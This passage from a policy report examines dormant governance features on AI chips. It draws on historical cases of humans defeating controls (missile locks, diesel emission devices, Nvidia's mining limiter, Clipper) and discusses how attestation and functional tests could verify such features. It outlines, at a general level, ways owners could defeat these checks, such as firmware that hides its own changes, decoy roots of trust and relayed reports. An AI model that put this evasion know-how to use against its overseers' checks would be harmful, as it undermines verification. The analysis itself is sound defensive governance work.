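An operator can also neutralise a control on purpose because it gets in the way of the job. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, accused the US Strategic Air Command of doing this to the missiles' technical locks, which were meant to prevent an unauthorised launch. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for much of the 1960s, what he had believed about those locks at the time.

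*How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's column on the missile locks at length. By his account, the Command quietly set the locks to all zeros, a combination everyone knew, and the launch checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. He thinks the Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might block a wartime order. If his account is right, the locks on what became a force of 1,000 missiles provided no protection for up to 15 years, and McNamara, the minister responsible, learned of this decades later from a former insider.

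The Pentagon rejects reports that the code for enabling Minuteman missiles was eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. In January 2014, after the House Armed Services Committee asked about the reports, the Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair saw the checklist himself, but it is less clear that he had direct knowledge of the Command's decision or its reasons. The Pentagon has the records, but it also has an interest in denying an embarrassing lapse. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Blair's checklist concerned the digits on a panel in the launch bunker, while the denial concerns the code that enabled the missile. The checklist and the denial could both be accurate if the panel was normally set to zeros. That would not fit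 Blair's statement that everyone knew the combination, however, so one side is wrong about something important. An independent test of the locks in 1970 could have resolved the disagreement.

The alleged motive matters for AI chips because a cloud company that fears a false or stolen activation order has a similar reason to put reliability first. Its engineers might not think of their actions as evasion.

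### Half a million pickups

Manufacturers fit diesel pickups with filters, catalysts and software that reduce pollution. Some owners remove these controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others want more power or better fuel economy. It is illegal to remove the controls or to sell products for doing so. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that 557,478 heavier diesel pickups lost all their controls between 2009 and 2019, about 15 per cent of the 3.8 million on the road that were new enough to have had them.

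The investigators based this number on sales records for products that remove the controls, not on truck inspections, and assumed that each sale meant one altered truck. They confirmed 352,109 sales, equivalent to 9 per cent of the same fleet, and extrapolated the rest to cover distributors whose records the agency did not have. The total leaves out 12 product lines with no sales data and every truck that lost only some of its controls. The agency therefore says that its figure is not a national estimate, and one of its officials called it "the floor", according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. An EPA podcast (2023) cites a staff member's estimate that the true rate could be as high as 40 per cent when partial tampering and other kinds of diesel truck are included.

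The surviving share was 91, 85 or perhaps 60 per cent, depending on what one counts. Owners had been removing controls for a decade by the time of the 2020 report, which DieselNet describes as apparently the first attempt in any country to measure such tampering.

Checks existed throughout that time. Every modern truck has a diagnostic system that monitors its emission controls, and many states inspect vehicles. But the products that remove the controls can also stop the diagnostic system from reporting a fault, and The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America* says that many altered trucks can pass a state or local inspection. An inspection that relies on a machine's report about itself is vulnerable if the owner can change the report, and attestation will have the same problem.

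The fine was also small, at up to $4,819 for each act of tampering by an individual in 2020. If an owner gains $1,000 over the life of the truck after paying for the alteration, then by the formula for when tampering pays, a fine of that size deters the owner only if the chance of detection is above 21 per cent. The agency went after the companies that made and sold the products rather than trying to reach that level truck by truck. The maximum fine for tampering was ten times higher for these companies, and in a few years the agency resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million devices.

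The timing of the truck tampering suggests that long dormancy periods are risky. About half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old, and over 85 per cent by the age of eight. The agency estimated these ages from the year each product was sold and the average model year of the trucks it fitted. If chips followed the same pattern, a check in the fourth year would come after about half of the eventual tampering had happened.

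The damage was also out of proportion to the number of trucks altered. A pickup without controls emits far more nitrogen oxide than a clean one, so the altered 15 per cent polluted as much as 9 million extra clean trucks would have. Tampering can therefore do serious damage even when 85 per cent of controls survive.

One reason to expect less tampering with dormant features is that they cost their owners nothing until activation, whereas emission controls are a monthly expense that owners can end immediately by removing them.

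### A limiter that the maker broke first

Of these cases, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining involved the most similar technology, because the control was in a GPU and its firmware and software. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect mining of Ethereum, then a popular cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed by about half. Miners would have to buy a separate line of products without display outputs. The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February.

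The limiter first failed within weeks. In March, Nvidia released a test version of its driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, that left the limiter out on most RTX 3060 cards. Nvidia said it had inadvertently included internal development code, and withdrew the driver. TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* notes that Nvidia had promoted the limiter as "unhackable" and that miners would certainly have copies of the driver by then. Two German technology sites had already confirmed that the driver removed the limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

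Nvidia's fix mainly protected cards sold later. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explains that cards shipped from mid-May onwards needed a newer driver and could not run the one from March. Existing owners could keep the old driver. A maker that accidentally signed the wrong firmware for an AI chip during the dormancy period would have the same problem, unless the chip rejected old versions from the day of sale.

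Outsiders took longer to defeat the limit. Mining programs at first restored limited cards to as much as 70 per cent of their full speed (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). On 7 May 2022, just over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). NiceHash soon said that it had restored every card in the series to either full speed or 90 per cent of it (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

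Nobody counted how many owners installed the software, so the share of cards on which the control still worked is unknown. But the method worked on a whole product line, and owners needed little more than a download for each additional card. The company that defeated the control advertised this publicly, so the failure was known without any investigation.

Nvidia later removed the limiter in an October 2022 driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, one card's mining speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million calculations a second. Mining was no longer profitable by then, so the removal harmed no one, but it shows that a feature can also disappear because its maker stops caring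 about it. An authority that wants a dormant feature to last would need to require the maker to maintain it.

Unlike a dormant feature, the limiter was always on, so miners trying to defeat it could tell from the card's speed whether an attempt had worked. Someone who tampers with a dormant feature gets no such confirmation, and may pay for an alteration that does nothing and find out only when the order to activate the feature comes.

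### An access field that only looked valid

Nvidia's security chief cites the Clipper chip as a warning against built-in controls. It is also a good example of a check that tests the wrong thing. The US government announced the chip in April 1993, after learning that the telephone company AT&T planned to sell a device that encrypted calls. Clipper would also encrypt calls, but with each call it would send an access field containing a scrambled copy of that call's key. Police with a warrant could intercept the field, get the secret needed to unscramble the key from two separate agencies, and listen to the call.

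*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts how Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested the Clipper chip's escrow system. The National Security Agency, which had designed the system, gave him sample devices from the same family as the chip and agreed that he could publish his findings. Within a year of the system's announcement, he had shown that a user could easily produce an access field that the receiving device would accept but that a wiretapper could not use.

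The receiving device checked the field on every call, so in one sense no control in this group was checked more often. But the device could only confirm that the field had the right form. The only full test was a wiretap, so the police would discover a forged field only when they tried to listen, after the call was over. An authority would be in a similar position if it received valid-looking reports from every chip for four years and learned at activation that the reports meant nothing.

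NIST (1994), the response from the government's standards agency, defended the design. It said that Clipper had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps, and stressed that the scheme was voluntary. That defence works for users who leave the law enforcement access field alone, but not for criminals who know that the police may be listening, and the government had built the field to deal with those criminals.

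The practical loss was small because hardly anyone used the chip. Only AT&T ever built a full product on it, at over $1,000 each, and the government itself agreed to buy a large number. Blaze thinks the scheme would have died even without the flaw, since encryption in software cost almost nothing and the store of users' keys would have been a tempting target. Police then found other ways to get evidence. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it did not stop them in any.

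The discovery is encouraging because one outsider, with sample hardware and permission to publish, found the flaw in about a year. If the agency had not shared the devices, the flaw might have stayed hidden until a wiretap failed.

### What made the losses large or small

The table compares the cases on the number of owners, the profit from tampering, the ease of copying a method and the regularity of checks.

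| Control | Owners | Profit from tampering | Ease of copying the method | Checks | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National alert | Thousands of broadcasters and cable companies | None | No method; faults arose separately or came from upstream | Weekly and monthly, but only of parts until 2011 | 18% of filers |
| Missile locks | One | No money, but fewer obstacles to a launch | One order would cover every missile | No known outside check | Disputed: all or none |
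| Diesel controls | Millions | Lower running costs, more power | Easy; companies sold finished products | State inspections, which many altered trucks could pass | At least 9%, probably 15% or more |
| Mining limiter | Very many | Up to double the mining speed | Very easy; a download | None on individual cards | Unknown share of cards; most of the effect on all models |
| Clipper access field | Few | Privacy from the police | Easy once published | Automatic on every call, but only of form | No count; every device had the weakness |

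In both cases of mass tampering, the tampering was profitable and easy to copy. A few skilled teams defeated the mining limiter, and any owner could then use their work. Most truck owners bought a product that someone else had developed. Clipper also had a weakness that could be exploited with an easily copied method, but there was little to gain from doing so because anyone who wanted privacy from the police could use a different kind of encryption.

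Frequent checks did little when they didn't test the function that mattered. Stations tested their equipment every week for years, yet 18 per cent still failed to receive the national alert. Clipper devices checked a field on every call but could not detect whether it would work. Reception improved after the agencies began testing the complete national alert, although it dropped in 2021.

Averaging these five cases would not give a valid loss rate for AI chips. They are well known largely because something went wrong, and a control that works without trouble for 30 years rarely gets a report. The national alert was dormant, but its owners had no reason to remove it. The truck owners and miners had a strong reason to remove their controls, but those were active from the first day. None of the five is a good precedent for a dormant feature that owners badly want to remove, and the evidence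 doesn't show whether such a feature would do better or worse than the diesel controls.

### Where data centres are different

The AI chips that matter most have far fewer owners than pickup trucks do. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier of AI development, typically with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and that the largest data centres under construction will cost billions of dollars. An agency could not examine 3.8 million trucks, but it could send inspectors to each of a few dozen very large data centres. These are also hard to hide, and their owners have far more to lose than a truck owner who risks a $4,819 fine.

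The small number of chip owners also makes losses more abrupt. The 15 per cent of diesel controls disappeared through hundreds of thousands of separate decisions, which makes the decline fairly smooth and predictable. If ten companies hold equal numbers of chips, the surviving share falls by ten percentage points each time one of them tampers with its chips, and a single political event could lead several to do so in the same week.

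A large owner doesn't need to buy a ready-made method because it can develop one in-house. At the invented costs used earlier for a method against firmware, an owner of 100,000 chips would pay $80 per chip, which is little for a chip worth $30,000. In-house work also wouldn't produce the evidence that exposed the other cases. The Environmental Protection Agency found its altered trucks through the invoices of the companies that sold the products, and miners announced their success publicly. A company that builds a method for its own use sends no invoices and has good reason to keep quiet. Former employees might still talk, as Blair did, though that took about three decades.

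These differences apply less to chips that have left the large data centres. O'Gara and colleagues contrast the few frontier developers with the many start-ups and academic researchers who also use AI hardware. If older chips pass to owners such as these start-ups and researchers during a long dormancy period, there will be more owners, they will have less to lose by risking each chip, and sellers of ready-made tampering methods will gain a market. The pickups and graphics cards would then be a better guide to what might happen.

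## What can a chip's own signed report prove about a feature that is switched off?

The cheapest way to check a dormant feature is to request an attestation, which is a report signed by the chip. This needs no visit and can cover every chip an authority knows about. But its value depends on what the report covers and which parts of the chip the owner can change.

### How a chip attests

The authority, or someone acting for it, is the verifier. The exchange has four steps.

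1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce. Nobody could have predicted it, so a reply that contains it cannot be a recording of an older reply.
2. The root of trust measures the firmware. It runs the firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. If even one bit of the file changes, so does the fingerprint.
3. The chip puts the nonce and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with the device key.
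4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares each fingerprint with a reference list of the values that genuine firmware produces.

The chip usually takes its measurements in stages when it powers on, before any request arrives. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework from the internet's technical standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a chain in which each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. The verifier has to trust the maker's claims about the bottom layer, called the root of trust.

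*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, describes how the company's GPUs sign their reports and how a verifier checks them. The GPU combines a secret in its fuses with its firmware measurements to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. The device key signs a certificate for the second key, and a chain of five certificates leads back to Nvidia. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case a corrupted driver supplies a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. The report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If any fingerprint doesn't match its reference value, the GPU is not in the expected state.

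### Dormant code and dormant circuits

Attestation works well for a dormant feature that consists only of firmware, because a fingerprint covers every byte of a file whether or not the chip ever runs it. If an owner deletes the unused code for a licence check, the fingerprint changes, and the authority can detect the deletion without switching the check on.

The root of trust has to measure the part of the firmware that contains the feature's code, and the reference values have to remain available. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes each reference file as a signed list of fingerprints for a particular version of the firmware or driver, so a verifier in 2031 may need the file for a version from 2027. Certificates can also expire during a long dormancy. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists an expiry date for each certificate chain among the fields in the company's attestation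 results, so a chip with an intact feature could fail a check because a certificate has expired.

A circuit is harder to check because it has no file to fingerprint. According to Nvidia, its reference files cover hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, its state while running, and low-level code that the driver loads. If an owner disables a usage meter by changing a setting that these files cover, the report will show the change. But if the meter itself has stopped working, every fingerprint can still match. The current version of the results has 31 fields for each GPU, including its unique identity, its firmware version and whether its debugging functions are on, but no field records whether a particular circuit works.

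A chip designer could add such a field. Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation software that measures code and also reads a device's registers, which are small stores of data inside its circuits. A dormant meter could hold an identification number in a register, and the firmware could copy that number into each report. This would show that something at the meter's address responds, but showing that the meter can count would take a functional test.

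### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. That description is fair if the attestation system is secure, but an activation order depends on more than genuine hardware and authentic firmware.

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This key answered | A valid signature on a fresh nonce | Someone may have copied the key into another device |
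| This firmware was loaded | Fingerprints that match the reference list | The firmware may have changed since, or the chip may refuse the next update |
| This circuit exists | A response from the circuit, or a physical inspection | The circuit may be broken or disconnected from the parts it governs |
| This circuit will act when told | A functional test | The circuit may fail after the test |

The imaginary accelerator sold in January 2027 has a dormant usage meter. In 2028 the connection between the meter and the chip's arithmetic units fails, through wear or tampering. In June 2029 the authority sends a nonce. The chip signs its report with a key that nobody has copied, and all the fingerprints match. The meter is still in the silicon and returns its identification number. It reads zero, as a dormant meter should, and the authority records a pass.

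In January 2031 the authority orders activation. The firmware switches the meter on, and the chip runs at full load for 30 days. At an illustrative 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, but the meter still reads zero. Every statement in the 2029 report was true. A working dormant meter would have produced an identical report, so nobody could have detected the fault from the report.

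A signed report is limited evidence even about firmware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. To rule this out, an inspector may have to take apart a sample of chips and scan the memory that holds the firmware. They still expect attestation to catch less sophisticated changes. They also warn that a verifier would need to confirm that an open-source root of trust is a working part of the chip and not a decoy, which could sign perfect reports without controlling the processor beside it.

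A signed report can show that a chip is running the expected firmware today, but not that it will accept the version that activation requires. A series of reports is better evidence. If a chip reports one version in March and a newer one in April, it was still accepting updates at some point between the two reports.

### What can change between checks

A report may describe an earlier state of the chip than the report's date suggests. The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a report's values may be much older than its signature, and a device's state may change immediately after it signs. If a chip measures its firmware at start-up in March and runs without a restart until June, its June report may contain the March measurements.

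Controls that must always work need their firmware to be present at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to verify this. One is to send requests at random times and require a fast reply. Another is a hardware counter that can only go up and does so whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

Gaps between checks matter less while the feature is dormant, because an owner who runs other firmware for a week and then restores the original has not escaped any active control. But the owner may have used that week to practice for the day activation is ordered, or to make a change that reports do not cover. With the hardware counter, the authority could check once a year and still learn that the chip had run unapproved firmware at some point.

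### Reports on behalf of another chip

A valid report can also come from the wrong machine. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user can verify a genuine server and still end up sending data to a different one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's signed measurements also do not show where a machine is. A location check can add this information by timing a reply signed with the device key.

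A report relayed from another machine can mislead someone who wants to know whether the machine at the other end of a connection is genuine. But an authority with a register of a company's 10,000 device keys can check whether every key has answered. A chip can sign only with its own key, so a chip that still works properly cannot answer for a missing one. To hide a missing chip, the owner would have to do more than redirect connections. They would have to copy the chip's key or keep its root of trust answering while the rest of the chip ran without restrictions. The check does not cover chips that were never on the register.

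### Data centres with no outside connection

Attestation normally uses a network to deliver the nonce, return the report, fetch reference values, and check for revoked certificates. Some verification services also depend on others. For example, Intel's service passes evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is unavailable.

Nvidia offers a product called Trust Outpost, by agreement, to customers whose systems have no outside connection. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, the product keeps copies of the reference and revocation data on the customer's premises. The owner can then check its own chips, but an outside authority learns nothing about them until it receives their signed reports. The local copies also go out of date, so a site could keep trusting a key that Nvidia revoked after the last update.

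An inspector could carry a nonce into a disconnected site and carry the signed reports out. To avoid a visit for every check, the authority could use a method that Birkholz and colleagues describe, in which many devices share one nonce for a set period. Suppose the authority publishes a new random number every Monday. Staff bring the number into the site on a storage device and send the signed reports back by courier. The authority then knows that the chips signed the reports after Monday's number was published. This method is too slow for surprise requests that need an immediate reply. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such requests may be incompatible with an isolated network.

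### Making silence mean something

Requiring every chip to report regularly during the dormancy period lets the authority ask the owner to explain any chip that stops. Without this rule, nobody may expect a report until activation, so a chip could stay silent for years and seem normal.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that must report daily, and a working chip misses 1 per cent of days at random. About 100 chips will miss their report on any given day, so one missed report is weak evidence that anything is wrong. But the chance that a particular working chip misses seven specified days in a row is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion, so a week without reports almost always has a lasting cause. Real outages are not independent, since a network fault can stop every chip in a building from reporting, but the owner can report such a fault and the authority can confirm it.

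If 3 per cent of the chips break permanently each year, about six stop reporting each week. The owner could return those six or show them to an inspector. If 500 stopped reporting in one week, the authority would know that something unusual had happened, possibly years before it needed the chips to execute a command.

Regular reports can reveal chips that an owner has disconnected, moved to a site without a connection or left on old firmware. They also keep the device key, network path and update system in regular use. But a chip with a broken meter will keep reporting normally. The weekly tests of the US alert system had the same weakness.

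Birkholz and colleagues mention a stronger arrangement, originally meant to counter malware that stops a device from restarting. A protected timer forces a restart if it stops receiving fresh results about the device's health. On an AI chip, a failure to report would then lead immediately to a restart, but only because part of the control had been active since the day of sale. Even ordinary daily reports mean that a feature is not fully dormant, which may matter to owners who already suspect a backdoor.

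Daily reports also reveal sensitive information. Nvidia's attestation service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, though Nvidia states in its contract terms that it deletes such data when it no longer needs it. A series of these records could show how many chips a customer runs, when it buys more and when it moves chips to another site. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would find that useful. Firmware versions are sensitive too. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can target a device better if they know it runs a vulnerable version.

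One technique lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. This protects owners' privacy, but the authority can't match the reports to individual chips in a register. If 9,990 anonymous reports arrive from 10,000 chips, the authority cannot tell which chips are missing. It also may not know that only ten are missing, unless the system stops chips from reporting twice. A better compromise might be for an independent body to verify the full reports and pass on only the exceptions. The standard architecture allows this because it separates the party that examines the evidence from the party that acts on the result.

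### What Nvidia offers now

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing system to regular reporting. The company previewed the software in December 2025 (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025)) and made it generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The customer installs a small program on each server. This program collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia for comparison with the reference values. Nvidia says these integrity checks run daily or on demand and return a pass or a fail. The program has public source code and cannot change a GPU's settings.

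Attestation through this software works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but doesn't check its integrity, even though H100s can attest by other means. Far fewer GPUs may therefore attest through the software than it monitors. The software also runs on a server that the owner controls. A signature protects the contents of a report, but it doesn't prevent the owner from stopping the reports. Only a rule such as Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds gives the owner a reason to keep the software running.

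Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that a chipmaker can run daily checks on chips it has already sold. Passing these checks today reveals nothing about a dormant governance feature, because Nvidia says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. But if a future GPU had a dormant licence check in its measured firmware, the same daily checks could detect its removal.

### How far to trust the hardware

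All this assumes that the owner cannot forge a report. Baker and colleagues judge the record of hardware security features to be "mixed at best", and cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. The count shows that such flaws are common in products from experienced firms, but it is hard to interpret by itself, because a company that looks harder finds more flaws and often repairs them.

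Baker and colleagues note that publicly known methods now defeat an iPhone's protections only if the owner has not updated the phone for several years. This is more encouraging, but an AI chip could easily go that long without an update while the feature is dormant.

The paper criticises Nvidia's GPUs for handling security in a processor that also has other jobs. Many of the experts interviewed for it favoured a separate region of the chip used only for security. Such a region is simpler to protect, but one expert said that researchers had broken the security of every such module they had obtained. Outside testing is also rare, according to academics interviewed for the paper, and a secure design may reduce performance, which chip firms are reluctant to accept.

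In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed several weaknesses that could allow false attestations from widely used commercial hardware, and one of these affected GPU attestation. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 findings by saying their products are not meant to withstand attacks that need physical access, and Intel (2025) confirmed this for its own products. After the 2026 disclosures, several vendors released updates, according to the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC. AMD acknowledges in its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* that an error in shared code affects security modules on its platforms.

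Intel and AMD's reply about physical access is reasonable for a customer who rents computing power and wants to keep outsiders from reading its data. But it excludes the chip's owner, who is the main attacker here.

If the flaw is in the circuitry, replacing the chip may be the only full remedy. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One estimate they cite suggests that Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023. If sales had stayed at that level, replacing four years of chips would cost $480 billion. That figure probably overstates the loss in value, because a four-year-old chip is worth far less than a new one, but sales have also grown since 2023. Baker and colleagues say that existing security features may prove good enough. They also think that replacing insecure chips may be feasible over a longer period,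 but an authority that discovers a flaw in the root of trust a month before activation will not have that time.

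## Can a dormant feature be tested without switching it on fully?

The hypothetical accelerator with the broken meter passed its 2029 check because attestation does not make the meter count. A functional test would make it count for a few seconds. Engineers who build cars and chemical plants have long dealt with the same problem, because a safety device may go unused for years and can break without anyone noticing before it is needed.

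### Self-tests in cars

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, calls this kind of hidden failure a latent fault. Suppose one circuit in a car calculates steering commands and another checks them. If the checking circuit breaks, the car still steers normally. The driver learns of the fault only when the steering circuit also fails and nothing catches the error. The standard therefore sets targets for the share of potential latent faults a design must reveal. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a talk by an Nvidia engineer (Saxena, 2021), gives these targets as 60, 80 or 90 per cent, depending on how dangerous a failure would be.

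Carmakers meet these targets partly with built-in self-tests, in which a chip feeds known patterns of 0s and 1s through its own circuits and compares the output with the correct answers. Nvidia's *IST* describes the version in its automotive chips. When the driver starts the car, a small controller takes over the whole chip, tests its logic and memory, and stores the results. The chip then restarts, software checks the results, and a separate microcontroller selects the response to any fault. Nvidia puts the coverage at over 90 per cent.

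Other chipmakers' coverage figures depend heavily on which parts of the chip they count. On its support forum, NXP reports 85 per cent coverage for logic and 99 per cent for memory, but only for the parts that its self-tests reach. The start-up test in an Infineon chip involves only 8 to 10 per cent of the chip's flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, because it targets only the safety circuits. A second test covers all the logic when the driver switches the car off and more time is available. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Test Moves In-System* thinks that about ten seconds are available once the car is parked.

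These percentages describe accidental faults, such as a wire that always carries a 0. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues present the standard's hardware metrics as evidence about random failures. An owner who tampers chooses the spot deliberately. A test with 99 per cent coverage catches nearly all accidental faults, but it may be useless against an owner who knows which 1 per cent it misses, especially if that part includes the connection between the licence check and the processor.

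### Partial tests in process plants

An emergency valve in a chemical plant can stand open for years but must close when something goes wrong. A full test closes it completely, which normally means taking the process offline, according to Process Industry Informer. Many plants therefore add partial tests, which move the valve a little without interrupting production. At the sites described in Process Industry Informer's *Partial Stroke Tests*, automatic devices turned the valve stem by at least 15 degrees, which is enough to show that the valve isn't stuck but not that it would shut tightly.

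*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, shows how much such a test helps. If a part fails at a rate of *λ* per year and staff test it every *T* years, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about *λT* / 2. HSE's example valve fails at a rate of 0.016 a year, so with a full test every four years, that chance is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2 per cent.

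Now suppose that staff add a partial test every three months. It can find faults that arise at a rate of 0.009 a year, while the other 0.007 must wait for the full test. The average becomes

0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 per cent. The partial test halves the risk, but testing every hour would bring it down only to 1.4 per cent, because the untested parts now cause nearly all of it. The average also hides how the risk grows. By the end of the fourth year, the chance that an untested part has failed is about 2.8 per cent. For a dormant feature, *T* is the whole dormancy period for any part that no test ever reaches.

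Even a full test can miss many faults. For one common type of valve, exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing* estimates that closing the valve completely finds 60 per cent of the dangerous failures that would otherwise go undetected, while closing it partway finds about 44 per cent.

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the shutdown systems in such plants, and ask how anyone will verify that an intervention has worked. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, the government would verify compliance only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. No clause requires a test beforehand. A company also would not have to report a shutdown that failed in its own structured testing, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes such tests. The bill's sponsor wants Congress to pass it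 in the session that ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

### A ladder of tests for chips

An authority could test a dormant feature in four ways, each closer to activation than the last. The illustrative costs below assume a training job that uses 10,000 accelerators, each rented for $3 an hour.

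| Test | What a pass shows | What stays untested | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test with outputs disconnected | The feature's logic makes the right decisions | The connection to the processor; the route for orders | A restart: about $0.50 per chip if it takes ten minutes |
| Harmless command with a signed reply | Orders arrive, and the keys and firmware work | Whether the feature can restrict the chip | Almost nothing |
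| One-second slowdown, measured from outside | The chip slows on command | Whether a restriction would last | About $4 |
| One-hour activation of 100 random chips | The whole chain works on those chips | All other chips; activation on a large scale | $300, or $30,000 if the whole job stops |

The self-test would need little new technology. An Nvidia patent, *In system test of chips in functional systems*, describes a way to test GPUs and other processors inside working systems. While the test patterns run, a controller isolates the chip and holds its external contacts in a safe state. A dormant licence check could be tested in the same way. The test would present it with a valid licence, an expired one and a forged one, and record each decision, while blocking the signal that would normally slow the processor. The patent allows new test patterns to be added after sale, so the owner could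 not prepare for a fixed list.

Disconnecting the outputs makes the test safe, but the test would then miss a broken connection between the licence check and the processor. The circuits also have to restart afterwards, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How to meet functional safety requirements with built in self test* points out, though an owner can fit the test into a restart that was due anyway. Keeping test circuitry away from the device key lowers coverage in one of the places where a governance feature most needs it, but designers have good reason to do so, since anything that can reach the key might expose it.

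Chips in data centres already undergo some testing in use. Synopsys' *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* advertises test circuits for AI chips that work after installation. Nvidia's diagnostic software takes less than 2.5 seconds in its shortest form, although Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics* warns that the software does not provide comprehensive hardware diagnostics. These examples suggest that owners would tolerate a short interruption, though none of them tests a governance feature.

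A harmless command can test a usage meter more thoroughly than it can test a licence check. The authority sends the chip a calculation of 10¹⁶ operations, which takes ten seconds at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and has the meter count them. The signed reading should rise by 10¹⁶. On the imaginary accelerator it would have stayed at zero, and the authority would have found the fault in 2029. But the owner also knows the right answer, so firmware under the owner's control could supply it. For a licence check, a signed reply shows only that the order arrived and that the chip accepted the signature, not that the chip would slow down.

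Slowing a chip for a second can test a dormant licensing feature without switching it on fully. An expired operating licence would take effect through a shutdown or, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts it, a severe slowdown, so the test uses the same action that activation would rely on. Chips that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest among them, so slowing one can delay the whole job. If 10,000 chips are training together this way, running one at half speed for a second delays them all by half a second, which adds up to 1.4 chip-hours, or about $4. Testing 100 chips one after another would cost about $420, but slowing them all at the same moment would still cost about $4 because the job waits only once.

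Activating the feature fully for an hour tests the order, the firmware update, the confirmation and the restriction together, as well as whether the chip returns to normal afterwards. This costs the owner $300 if the 100 chips are spares and up to $30,000 if the whole training job has to stop. Cloud companies already spend more than an hour on quality checks. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes validating GPUs for hours to several days. An authority could run its test during these checks at almost no cost to the owner, but the owner would then know when to expect it.

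Some faults appear only at large scale. A server that can issue 100 licences may fail when 100,000 chips request one on the same morning, and part of the 2011 failure of the US alert system began near the top of the network. A one-hour test also cannot show that a monthly licence will expire, unless the authority issues a test licence that lasts only a few minutes. The number of chips to include and how often to repeat the test are statistical questions.

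### One design, step by step

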